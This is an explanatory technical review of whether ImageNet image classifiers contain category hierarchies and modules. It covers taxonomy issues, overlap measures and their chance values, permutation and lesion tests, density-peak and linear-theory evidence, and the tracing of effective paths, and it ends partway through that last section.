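# Modules and category hierarchies in vision networks

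## Category hierarchies, paths, modules and the measures of overlap

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as beagle, fire engine or teapot. Many of the best-studied classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. These classes fit into a taxonomy, a tree in which each category is a kind of the category above it. For example, a beagle is a dog, a dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. An ordinary classifier is trained only on the images and their class labels, without being given this tree or any other information about how the classes are related.

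Researchers have looked for category hierarchies inside trained networks. Some look for modules, which are sets of parts that a network uses for one group of classes, such as animals, and largely doesn't need for others. If networks were divided this way, researchers could study one module at a time, and engineers could extract the module that recognises vehicles and use it elsewhere. If one shared mechanism handles every class, there is little to study or reuse separately.

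A classifier processes an image in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds up the results and passes them on. In a convolutional layer, a small set of weights slides across the image and produces a map of responses called a channel, with one number for each position. A layer computes many channels, each with its own weights. The responses, called activations, change with every image, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, call the full list of activations that an image causes in a layer its representation at that layer. This representation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each activation.

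Here, a unit is one neuron or one channel. A path is the set of units or connections that some method marks as important for one image or one class. A circuit is defined more strictly, as a subnetwork that still computes a chosen output when the rest of the network is removed.

### The ImageNet tree

ImageNet's taxonomy comes from WordNet, a lexical database from Princeton University that groups words of the same meaning into "synsets" and links each noun synset to the more general ones above it. ImageNet's builders attached photographs to these synsets. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that they had filled 21,841 synsets with about 14 million images by August 2014. For the yearly competition, the organisers picked 1,000 synsets, none of which is an ancestor of another, so "beagle" is a class but "dog" is not. Doimo and colleagues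 count 1,000 leaves and 860 internal nodes in the resulting trimmed tree. Any internal node with several leaves below it can serve as a superclass.

The tree has seven top-level categories, but 95% of the images fall under two of them, artefacts and animals, in a ratio of 55 to 45. Many of the animal classes are dogs. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 synsets with dog breeds, and Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021) report 120 breeds in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*. Only three classes, groom, baseball player and scuba diver, belong to the branch for persons (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). A network trained on this list has to make very fine distinctions among dogs and almost none among people. If an experimenter finds units devoted to dogs, the choice of classes may largely explain them.

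WordNet also has faults as a guide to visual similarity. It organizes categories by word meaning, and *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) gives the example of "umbrella" and "roof", which are siblings because both are coverings. The subtree under "dog" is 25 times the size of the one under "cat", so depth in the tree is a poor guide to how specific a category is. Some nodes have more than one parent, so WordNet is not strictly a tree. Santurkar and colleagues rebuilt the hierarchy by hand around visual characteristics. They showed people unnamed groups of images and asked them to sort new images into the groups. People did better with the rebuilt superclasses than with WordNet's own.

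### Kind, look and setting

Two classes can be similar in several ways. Taxonomic similarity is closeness in the category tree. For example, *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) measures it as the inverse of the shortest path between two classes. Visual similarity concerns shape, colour and texture. Contextual similarity concerns the things and places that tend to appear together. Researchers who find similar paths for beagles and wolves need to determine which kind of similarity they have found, which is difficult.

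In *Not just a matter of semantics*, Brust and Denzler (2018) measured how closely the semantic similarity of classes matches their visual similarity. They scored every pair of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of very small photographs, with five WordNet measures and five visual ones. The rank correlation between the two averages was 0.23. A measure that recorded only whether two classes were the same or different already gave 0.17, and WordNet with its concepts shuffled gave no correlation. The link is therefore real but weak, at least by these measures. The five visual measures hardly agreed with each other (0.17 on average, against 0.89 for the WordNet measures), and several were simple comparisons of pixels, so better measures of visual similarity might well raise the correlation. The visual measure based on the mistakes of trained networks agreed more closely with WordNet, at 0.39.

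Semantic and visual similarity can disagree in either direction. An orchid and a sunflower are both flowers but look little alike. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) found that a soccer ball and a football helmet, which are far apart in WordNet, are close together when compared through a network's outputs. The largest disagreements that Brust and Denzler found all paired "forest" with an animal, because photographs of the animal tend to have a forest in the background.

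Even if the correlation over all pairs is weak, the problem remains for the broad superclasses that most experiments use, because animals as a group tend to differ from artefacts in outline and texture. Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used two image sets designed to separate shape from category. One had 32 pictures, half of them animals, with elongated and compact shapes equally common in both halves; it included a slug and a wooden spoon, a guinea pig and a squash. The other crossed six categories with nine shapes. In all four networks they tested, category information stayed near or below chance through most of the layers and peaked at the last layer they examined, where its correlation with people's judgements of category reached 0.34 to 0.42 on the 32-picture set. Networks therefore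 carry some information about category that shape cannot explain, but it emerges in the late layers.

Vision networks can also represent objects as similar because they appear in the same contexts. Aminoff, Baror and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual associations represented both in neural networks and human behavior*, tested VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier, on pictures of objects that belong together, such as a bicycle and a helmet, each on a plain white background. In the last hidden layer, the representations of associated objects were about twice as similar as those of unrelated objects, and the representations of two pictures from the same category were about three times as similar. Associated objects were no more alike than unrelated ones in their pixels or edges, so the network must have learned the association from its training photographs. *The representational hierarchy in human and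 artificial visual systems* reports a related effect in four networks, whose final layers place animals near the scenes in which they usually occur. A cluster of sea creatures inside a classifier could therefore reflect their shared biology, their streamlined bodies or the blue water around them in photographs.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

A representation is hierarchical if its distances follow the nested taxonomy, so that the points for beagles lie close to those for poodles, somewhat further from those for cats and a long way from those for trucks. Evidence for a hierarchy consists of such distances, preferably measured with shape and setting held constant. These distances don't show which units are active for which classes. Every unit in a layer could be active for every class, at levels that differ a little between dogs and cats and a lot between dogs and trucks.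 The geometry would then be perfectly hierarchical, although the same units would be active for all classes.

The claim about shared parts is that the paths of related classes overlap more than those of unrelated classes. Testing it requires comparing sets of units or connections. Pérez-Arnal, Vilalta and colleagues (2018) come close to showing this in *A Visual Distance for WordNet*. Over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they found that categories from the same semantic family shared more features with unusually high activations than categories from different families did. However, a high activation does not prove that the network uses the feature to reach its answer. Full support for the claim would require evidence that the overlapping units matter for those classes.

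Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, define a module by its function, as a subset of weights responsible for a particular task. They object to definitions based on activation statistics or clusters in the wiring, since tightly connected units may have no identifiable function. The evidence that counts comes from a lesion test, in which switching off the proposed module should lower accuracy on its own classes but not on the others.

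Related classes can share more units than unrelated ones even in a network without modules. Suppose a layer has 100 units and every class uses 50 of them. Beagles and poodles share 30 units, while beagles and trucks share 25. If each unit serves some animals and some vehicles, removing any set of units would harm vehicle classes as well as animal classes. Conversely, a network might have clean modules that cut across the taxonomy, such as modules for indoor and outdoor scenes or for round and long things.

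### Density and overlap

The density of a path is the share of all units or connections that it contains. A path that contains 50 of a layer's 100 units has density 0.5. Many papers report "sparsity" instead, which means the share kept in some papers and the share removed in others, so their figures need converting before they can be compared.

For two paths A and B, the Jaccard overlap is the number of elements in both, divided by the number in at least one:

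J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard overlap is 0 for paths with nothing in common and 1 for identical paths. In the example above, it is 30/70, or 0.43, for beagles and poodles, and 25/75, or 0.33, for beagles and trucks.

Jaccard overlap has a blind spot when the two paths differ in size. Csordás and colleagues trained one network to add and to multiply, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if every weight for addition had also served multiplication, the Jaccard overlap could not have exceeded 1/3.8, or 0.26. They therefore report a second measure, intersection over minimum, which divides the shared elements by the size of the smaller path:

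M(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Intersection over minimum equals 1 whenever the smaller path lies entirely inside the larger. A high value combined with a low Jaccard overlap suggests that the smaller path is nested in the larger one. If both measures are low, this suggests that the paths use separate parts of the network.

Neither number means anything until one knows what chance would produce. Suppose that a layer has N elements and that two paths each include any given element with probability p, independently of each other. Both paths then include it with probability p², so they share about Np² elements. At least one path includes it with probability 2p − p², so the union has about N(2p − p²) elements. Dividing the two gives the expected Jaccard overlap:

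Np² / N(2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

The number of elements cancels out. For unequal densities p and q, the same steps give pq/(p + q − pq). Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, prove that this is the exact expected value under independence, given a suitable convention for two empty sets. They study birds on islands and fish in lakes, but the same mathematics applies here. In a large layer, the chance value of intersection over minimum is roughly the density of the larger path.

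| Density of both paths | Chance Jaccard overlap | Chance intersection over minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.052 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Ecologists have made the mistake that this table describes. *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* criticises the habit of treating 0.33 as the chance value for all species, when it holds only for species that occupy half of the sites. The same mistake is easy to make with networks, whose layers can differ widely in density. Raw overlaps from layers of different density cannot be compared. For example, an overlap of 0.90 in a layer where paths have density 0.93 would be 24% of the way from chance to complete overlap, and an overlap of 0.20 in a layer where paths have density 0.052 would be 18% of the way. The two layers would be rather similar, despite the large difference in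 raw overlap. Merging the paths of many images into one path for a class also raises density, and therefore chance overlap.

Chung and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected overlap from the observed one, so that chance overlap scores zero. A score above zero is easy to reach, though, because some channels probably help with nearly every image, for instance by detecting edges. These shared channels raise the overlap of every pair of classes above chance, even beagle and truck. Overlap above p/(2 − p) therefore shows that paths are not independent draws, but not that the overlap is related to categories.

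Measured overlap also depends on which elements are counted. Two classes may use the same unit through different weights, and Csordás and colleagues argue that units can simply pass signals along while the weights do the computing. Overlap would then be high if measured in units and very low if measured in weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compares the circuits of a dense network with those of copies that had some of their weights removed. For successful runs, structural overlap, which is based on connections, was 0.33 with the 50%-sparse copy and 0.17 with the 90%-sparse copy. Overlap between sets of routing heads, which are larger components, stayed close to 0.63 in both cases. Each figure comes from a single pair of networks, so the exact values deserve little confidence, but the two measures give very different impressions of how much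 the circuits share.

### Testing for the taxonomy

To test whether overlap follows the taxonomy, a researcher can compute it for every pair of classes in one layer, average it over pairs within the same superclass, and subtract the average over pairs from different superclasses. Any grouping of the classes will give some difference, so researchers usually use a permutation test to compare the result with chance. The researcher shuffles the class labels among the superclasses, keeping each superclass the same size, and recomputes the difference, perhaps 1,000 times. If none of 1,000 shuffles yields a difference as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation (p is about 0.001). Zeman and colleagues shuffled image labels 1,000 times to set the significance threshold for their correlations.

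The shuffle has to move whole classes rather than individual pairs, because each of the thousand classes appears in 999 of the 499,500 pairs. If the test treats the pairs as independent, the result will look overwhelmingly significant even when a few odd classes are responsible. The 120 dog breeds form 7,140 pairs, while a superclass of ten classes forms 45, so "overlap within superclasses" is largely overlap among dogs unless one averages within each superclass first. It also helps to repeat the test inside the animal branch, since a difference over the whole tree may reflect only the division between animals and artefacts.

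Even a well-built permutation test rules out only chance. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to appearance and setting as well as to the taxonomy, so a network that sorted images purely by texture could pass. Researchers can address this by matching pairs for visual similarity or by using images like those with the slug and the spoon.

Another control is to run the whole procedure on an untrained network of the same design and attribute to training only the overlap beyond what that network shows. This is needed because random weights usually turn similar images, such as two photographs of brown animals on grass, into somewhat similar activations. A method that marks the most active units will therefore tend to find more overlap between related classes even in an untrained network. The control works best for methods that trace activity. A method that looks for the units behind correct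 answers will find little in an untrained network, because its answers are no better than chance.

### Lesions

Establishing what a network's parts do requires intervening on them, because circuits that share few parts can still have related functions. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five language models. Half of the tasks concerned grammatical form and half concerned knowledge and reasoning. Circuits for the grammatical tasks overlapped little with each other or with circuits for the other tasks, so counting shared parts revealed no common "grammar" region. Yet each circuit performed the other tasks in its own group better than those in the opposite group.

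Suppose that a method proposes part A of a network for animals and part V for vehicles. If removing A ruins accuracy on animals but does not affect accuracy on vehicles, A may be a module for animals, or animals may just be harder to classify. Telling 120 dog breeds apart is hard, and almost any damage might affect the hardest distinctions first. If removing V with A intact then lowers accuracy on vehicles but not on animals, a difference in difficulty cannot explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. In practice the effects are matters of degree, so researchers should report the size of each loss along with the verdict.

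Csordás and colleagues found a clear separation of weights by task in a toy problem. They trained a network to compute two sums, a + b and c + d (modulo 100), with separate inputs and outputs for each. They then froze the weights and learned a mask, a set of on-off switches that kept only the weights needed for one sum. Inverting the mask removed exactly those weights. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, removing the weights for the first sum left accuracy at 2% on that sum and 100% on the other. Removing the weights for the second sum left accuracy at 99% on the first and 2% on the second. The separation was less clear in a plain feedforward network, where accuracy on the first and second sums was 20% and 94% after the first removal, and 92% and 21% after the second.

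However, the network had learned addition twice, once in each part, apparently because the two sums had different inputs and outputs. A double dissociation therefore shows that two tasks use separate parts of a network, but those parts may still perform the same computation. In image classifiers, the last layer normally gives each class its own weights by design, so a separation found there does not result from training.

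Hanna and colleagues warn that lesioning a unit by setting its activation to zero can push a network into a state that never occurred in training, where accuracy falls whether or not the unit mattered. Replacing the activation with its average does less harm, and replacing it with the activation from another input avoids most of the problem. Lesions can show that units are necessary for a task but not that they are sufficient, so a proposed circuit must also be shown to work alone. Inverted masks suit only fully disjoint parts, because removing one group's part also removes any weights it shares with a second group and so worsens performance on the second group. Large lesions impair performance on almost everything, so a fair comparison also removes random sets of the same size from the same layers and checks that removing the proposed module does more selective damage.

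## Class hierarchy in networks' representations, and why it does not require modules

Networks trained on a flat list of classes still arrange those classes in a hierarchy, as their mistakes show. A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the images of the true class that the network assigned to the predicted class. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) computed these matrices for public ImageNet classifiers and reordered the rows and columns to put similar classes next to each other. More than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks, one for natural objects such as animals and plants and one for artefacts. Only about half would have done so if the errors had been spread evenly over all classes. Each block contained smaller blocks that held most of its confusions,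 and ordering the classes by WordNet gave the same pattern.

Alsallakh and colleagues trained AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional classifier, and computed its confusion matrix after each epoch (one pass through the training images). The two large blocks were already visible after the first epoch, and smaller groups emerged within them in the second. By the end of training, the remaining confusions were mostly between classes in the same narrow group.

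### Where groups and classes separate

A confusion matrix describes only the network's final answers. To examine earlier layers, Alsallakh and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's features. A linear classifier scores each class by a weighted sum of the features, so its accuracy measures how easily such sums can distinguish the classes at that layer. Early layers separated the broad groups almost as well as the output layer did, while separating narrow groups required deeper layers.

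Alsallakh and colleagues used this finding to redesign AlexNet. They attached extra outputs to its convolutional layers during training and removed them afterward. The output at the first layer had to sort images into three broad groups, and those at later layers had to sort them into more groups. The share of images whose correct class was missing from the network's five best guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. They attribute the whole improvement to the hierarchy, but the extra outputs also gave the early layers a more direct training signal, which might have helped even if the groups had been arbitrary.

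Doimo and colleagues looked for groups of images without using the class labels. They recorded the representations of 90,000 images, 300 from each of 300 ImageNet classes, at many layers of ResNet-152, a much deeper convolutional network. At each layer, they estimated how densely the images were packed around each image from the distance to its 30th nearest neighbour. An image in a denser spot than all its neighbours marks a peak, and every other image joins the peak of its nearest denser neighbour. They merged two peaks if the dip in density between them was small enough to be sampling noise. They then checked which classes each peak contained.

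| Layer of ResNet-152 | Main density peaks |
|---|---|
| 0 (pixels) | Two, roughly light images and dark images |
| 34 | One |
| 97 | Two, mostly animals and mostly artefacts |
| 142 | The same two, holding 97% of the images |
| 145 | Small groups begin to split off, such as convertibles with minivans |
| 148 | Some single classes, and groups such as birds, insects and ships |
| 152 | About one per class |

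Doimo and colleagues measured how well the peaks matched the categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect match. Between layers 97 and 142, the index for the division into animals and artefacts reached 0.22. With two groups of equal size, that value would correspond to sorting about three images in four correctly, so the two peaks still mixed the categories considerably. The index for the 300 classes stayed near 0 up to layer 142 and then rose to 0.55. The share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours that belonged to its own class also rose from 0.10 at layer 142 to 0.72 within about ten layers.

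The broad division remained after the peaks split. Doimo and colleagues joined the peaks of the output layer into a tree, starting with those separated by the shallowest dips. The top split in the animal part of the tree separated mammals from other animals. Dogs, birds and reptiles formed their own branches below it, and similar dog breeds joined first.

The late, sudden jump in neighbours of the same class appeared in all six ResNet and VGG networks compared, not only in ResNet-152. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) extended the analysis of peaks to other designs. VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, had two large peaks at layer 15, one 70% animals and the other 57% objects, which broke up in its last three layers. AlexNet's peaks mixed classes throughout, and even at its output the index for the 300 classes was only 0.05. The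 change was more gradual in a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches that exchange information through a mechanism called attention. Two clusters of mostly animals split off after the seventh of its 24 blocks, while 40,000 images remained in one mixed peak.

The sharpness of the transition depends partly on the measure. When Doimo trained linear classifiers on the layers of ResNet-152, their accuracy rose almost steadily with depth. It levelled off around layer 124 for animals against objects, but only after layer 151 for the 300 classes. A linear classifier can divide a continuous cloud of points, whereas the density method can detect groups only if there are gaps between them. This probably explains why Alsallakh and colleagues could separate broad groups in early layers although the density peaks appear late. With both methods, broad groups become separable before classes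 do.

In an untrained ResNet-152, which Doimo analysed as a baseline, more than 85% of images stayed in clusters of over 1,000, so the division into classes is a result of training. That training need not involve labels. Image GPT is a transformer trained to generate images without class labels, yet around its 20th layer 35% of an image's nearest neighbours belonged to the same class, close to the 37% at AlexNet's output. Its peaks did not match the 300 classes, but most of the medium-sized peaks consisted almost entirely of animals or almost entirely of objects.

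### Agreement with WordNet

These experiments show a hierarchy in a handful of networks but don't measure how closely it follows the taxonomy. Filus and Domańska (2025), in *How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories*, define a Semantic Similarity Alignment Degree to measure this. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights for each class, which serves as a template for that class. They compute the cosine similarity between every pair of templates and compare it with how close the two classes are in WordNet, measured by the shortest path between them. The method needs no images, so they could apply it to 42 ImageNet networks (24 convolutional networks and 18 transformers, including hybrids of the two).

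The agreement between the two sets of similarities depends greatly on which of several measures is used. Cosine similarity ranged from 0.818 to 0.857 across the networks, but it does not subtract the averages, so two lists of mostly positive numbers can score high even if they are unrelated. Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely the two lists agree on the order of the class pairs, is more informative here, and it ranged from 0.079 to 0.375.

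| Network | Type | Rank correlation with WordNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Convolutional | 0.375 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 0.322 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 0.295 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.265 |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 0.184 |
| MobileNetV2 | Convolutional | 0.108 |
| MobileViT-small | Hybrid | 0.079 |

Neither transformers nor convolutional networks clearly agree more with WordNet. Among the transformers, the Swin family, which processes an image at several scales, agreed more than the plainer DeiT family. Filus and Domańska found that larger networks tended to agree more, especially among transformers, but this order was reversed within some families. For example, the smallest of the three ConvNeXt networks they tested, ConvNeXt-T, scored higher than the other two. More accurate transformers also agreed more with WordNet, but convolutional networks showed a slight tendency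 the other way, and the two VGG networks had the highest agreement overall with modest accuracy.

Some of the disagreement comes from weaknesses in WordNet. Its closest classes to "ski" are a lighter, a pick and a remote control, while ConvNeXt-T's are a snowmobile, a dogsled and an alp, which share a setting with skis. Four of the five networks in the examples also placed the scuba diver among the five classes closest to the tiger shark. A network can therefore score low because it sensibly groups classes by context.

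In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) measured how specific the similarities between classes are. They linked each class to classes with similar templates and recorded the depth of each pair's most specific shared ancestor in the WordNet taxonomy. In eight networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the average depth was mostly between 7 and 8, compared with 8 to 9 when they built the links from WordNet itself. They interpret this as a detailed semantic hierarchy, which seems generous, because on the path down to "golden retriever" level 7 is "animal" and level 8 is "chordate". DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and CLIP, which learned from images with captions, scored about as high as the classifiers or slightly higher, although neither used ImageNet class labels.

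### Why broad distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, offer an explanation for the order of learning. They study a deep linear network, which multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations h, then multiplies h by a second matrix W₂ to get its prediction. A single matrix could replace the two, so the extra layer adds nothing to what the network can compute, but it does change the order in which the network learns.

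Each input identifies one item, such as a canary, and the network has to predict that item's properties. Saxe and colleagues break the correlations between items and properties into separate modes, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Each mode pairs a distinction among the items, such as animal against plant, with the properties that go with it. Its strength s, the singular value, is larger the more of the variation in the data it explains. If the weights start out small and random, the network learns each mode independently of the others. A mode that starts at a small value ε comes within ε of its full strength after a time

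t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. Apart from the logarithm, a mode that is three times as strong takes a third of the time.

For example, take a dog, a cat, a car and a truck. The dog and the cat share four properties (eyes, fur, legs and a tail), and the car and the truck share four others (wheels, doors, windows and an engine). Each item also has one property of its own, such as barking, so it has five properties in total and shares four with its partner and none with the other pair. The distinction between animals and vehicles puts partners on the same side, so their shared properties are added, giving s² = 5 + 4 = 9. The distinction between dog and cat puts partners on opposite sides, so their shared properties are subtracted, giving s² = 5 − 4 = 1, and the same holds for car and truck. Leaving out a common scale factor, the strengths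 are 3 for the broad distinction and 1 for each fine one. The broad distinction explains 9/(9 + 1 + 1), or 82%, of the variation among the four items.

The table shows how much of each distinction a network has learned if every mode starts at 0.01. The last column is for a shallow network, which has one matrix instead of two.

| Time (in units of τ) | Animal or vehicle, deep network | Dog or cat, deep network | Either distinction, shallow network |
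|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 6% | about 61% |
| 1.9 | over 99% | 31% | 85% |
| 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 99% |

When the deep network has learned to tell animals from vehicles, it has learned less than a third of the difference between a dog and a cat. In the meantime, it treats both partly as an average animal, so it predicts that the cat barks a little. Saxe and colleagues show the same kind of temporary error in their example, where the prediction that a salmon can fly rises before it falls. The shallow network learns all the distinctions at the same pace.

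Saxe and colleagues also prove a more general result for items generated by letting properties mutate down the branches of a tree, much as in evolution. The broader splits in such data always have larger singular values, so a deep linear network trained on it must learn them before the finer ones.

In the theory, the hierarchy lies in the properties that the network has to predict, and the inputs are almost uncorrelated, whereas in ImageNet the labels are flat and the similarities lie in the photographs. Real classifiers also have nonlinear layers, so the theory applies to them only by analogy.

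The order of learning in real networks fits the theory. The early blocks in AlexNet's confusion matrix are one example. Doimo found another in ResNet-152, where after one epoch of training, 90% of an image's nearest neighbours at the output were on its own side of the divide between animals and objects. The match between the peaks and the 300 classes improved gradually over all 90 epochs. Similarly, *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* reports that the class templates of six networks rose quickly in agreement with WordNet at the start of training, while accuracy was still low. The similarity between each class and its closest neighbours peaked after about 15 epochs in convolutional networks and 40 in transformers, and then fell as the networks learned to tell similar classes apart.

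### The same hierarchy with and without modules

The theory also shows why a hierarchy does not imply modules. Saxe and colleagues' solution determines the hidden activations only up to an arbitrary rotation. Suppose that a matrix R rotates the hidden activations and that the next layer's weights absorb the reverse rotation, Rᵀ. The output is then the same for every input:

(W₂Rᵀ)(Rh) = W₂h

A rotation also preserves all distances and angles, so every pair of classes stays as similar as before. But it changes which units respond to which classes.

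In a hidden layer with two units, one might respond only to animals and the other only to vehicles. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees gives a second network with the same outputs.

| Class | Activations, original network | Activations, rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (4, 0) | (2.8, 2.8) |
| Cat | (3, 0) | (2.1, 2.1) |
| Car | (0, 3) | (−2.1, 2.1) |
| Truck | (0, 4) | (−2.8, 2.8) |

In both networks, the distance from dog to cat is 1 and the distance from dog to car is 5. In the original network, the Jaccard overlap between the units active for dogs and those active for trucks is 0. In the rotated network, every class activates both units, so every overlap is 1, which is also the chance value when all paths have density 1.

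The two networks also respond differently to a lesion. Switching off the first unit of the original network erases its responses to both animals and leaves its responses to both vehicles unchanged. In the rotated network, the same lesion gives the dog and the truck identical activations, (0, 2.8). After the next layer undoes the rotation, both become (2, 2), with equal evidence for an animal and for a vehicle. The cat and the car both become (1.5, 1.5). The original network therefore has two perfect modules and the rotated one has none, although they compute the same function.

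None of the evidence for hierarchy described so far could distinguish these two networks. They have the same outputs, so their confusion matrices would be identical. Doimo points out that such rotations don't change the measure of shared neighbours. They don't change the density peaks either, because those also depend only on distances. If the rotated layer is the one just before the output, the class templates rotate with it, so their agreement with WordNet doesn't change.

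Most classifiers are not linear, however. Many apply a function called ReLU to each unit, which replaces negative activations with zero. In the original network above, no activation is negative, so a ReLU would change nothing. In the rotated network, it would turn the car's activations from (−2.1, 2.1) into (0, 2.1). Undoing the rotation would then give (1.5, 1.5) instead of (0, 3), and the network could no longer classify the car as a vehicle. With a ReLU, one can still reorder the units or rescale each by a positive number without changing the network's outputs, but a general rotation changes them.

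Individual units can therefore have a special role in a real classifier, but training does not necessarily assign them to categories. They might respond to poses or textures that many categories share, or the network might represent a category as a direction across many units. The second possibility is one reason researchers also use sparse autoencoders to search for such directions. Finding out which of these happens requires measuring trained networks.

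Alsallakh and colleagues made early measurements of this kind in GoogLeNet, another convolutional classifier. They looked for units that responded strongly to most images of a group and weakly to most other images. For wheeled vehicles, they found none in an early layer but several in a later one. Some of the units that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, apparently because they detected a pose common to both. For devices, no unit in the network clearly separated the group from everything else. These measurements record units' activity rather than the effects of removing them, but they suggest that the units of a trained classifier match the taxonomy much less closely than the distances between classes do.

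## Effective paths: how much wiring classes share in ResNet-50 and on CIFAR-100

*Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that works backwards from a network's predicted class to identify the parts that produced the prediction. These parts form an effective path, which is like a record of the lines of code a program ran on a particular input. The method's main purpose was to detect adversarial images, which someone has altered to fool a classifier. Comparing the paths of different classes can also show whether a network uses the same parts to recognize, for example, beagles and poodles.

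### Tracing a path backwards

A unit's value is a sum of contributions, one for each incoming connection. Each contribution is the activation of the unit at the other end multiplied by the weight of the connection. The procedure starts in the last layer with a single unit, the one that holds the score of the predicted class. It ranks that unit's contributions from largest to smallest and keeps the fewest that together supply at least a share θ of the unit's value. In symbols, if the unit has value v and receives activations aᵢ through weights wᵢ, the procedure looks for the smallest set K of inputs for which

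Σ wᵢaᵢ ≥ θv (adding over the inputs i in K)

The connections in K and the units they come from join the path. The procedure repeats this step for each of those units, moving back one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. The researcher chooses θ between 0 and 1.

For example, take a unit with five inputs.

| Input | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
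| B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| D | 4.0 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| E | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2.1. If θ is 0.5, the kept inputs must supply at least 1.05, which A does alone. Raising θ to 0.8 raises the threshold to 1.68, which takes both A and B. With θ at 0.5, only A joins the path. A's value is 2.0, so the inputs kept one layer further back must supply at least 1.0. If A's two largest inputs contribute 0.7 and 0.6, both join the path, and it begins to widen.

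Input D has the largest activation of the five and changes the unit's value more than B does, but it can never join the path because its contribution is negative. The positive contributions always add up to at least the unit's value (leaving aside the constant that many units add), so the procedure never needs a negative one. C is also left out, even if θ is 1, because A and B already supply 2.7. An effective path therefore includes only connections that raised the predicted class's score, and omits those that lowered it or lowered the scores of rival classes. A network might recognise a beagle partly because some connections reduce the score for basset hounds, and the beagle's path would omit those connections even though they affected the prediction.

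The procedure works similarly for other kinds of layers. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives input only from a small window of the previous layer, so the procedure ranks the contributions from that window. Max pooling shrinks a channel by passing on only the largest value in each window, so the procedure follows only that input. In average pooling, each value in the window contributes in proportion to its size.

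ResNet-50 also has skip connections, which add the activations of an earlier layer to those of a later one. A unit after such an addition receives two contributions, one from the skip connection and one from the layers it bypasses. If θ is 0.5, the larger contribution is always enough on its own, so applying the rule directly follows one branch and drops the other, even if they contributed 51% and 49%.

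With a θ of 0.5, the path can account for much less than half of the final score, because the shares compound from layer to layer. If every contribution is positive and the kept inputs supply exactly half of each unit's value, the path accounts for a quarter of the score after two layers and 0.4% after eight, the depth of AlexNet. The true share is higher, since the kept inputs usually supply more than θ requires. Tracing alone can't establish that an effective path is a circuit. That would require removing everything else and checking that the network still recognises the image.

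Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, ran a similar test but traced the paths differently, using layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the predicted class's score among the units of each layer so that the shares sum to the score. In every layer they kept the units with the largest shares until the total exceeded a fraction α of the score. Because α is always a fraction of the final score, the loss from dropping units does not compound from layer to layer. They then zeroed the activations of the path's units, and separately those of all other units, and counted how often the network's answer changed.

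| Network and images | α | Average share of units kept per layer | Answers changed without the path | Answers changed without the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 10.2% | 100% | 12.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 0.7 | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 0.9 | 65.9% | 99.9% | 13.2% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. On CIFAR-10, the network gave the same answer for 99.9% of the images after losing more than 80% of its units, so the small path that remained was nearly sufficient. The fourth column is weaker evidence, since removing a random tenth of the units might also change many answers. The ImageNet paths were much larger, yet the network still changed about one answer in eight without the units outside the path. These results suggest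 that tracing backwards can find the parts that matter for a single image, although they concern relevance paths and not the effective paths of Qiu and colleagues.

### From an image to a class

An effective path is defined for a single image. Qiu and colleagues form a class's path by taking the union of its images' paths, so the beagle path contains every connection that is in the path of at least one beagle photograph.

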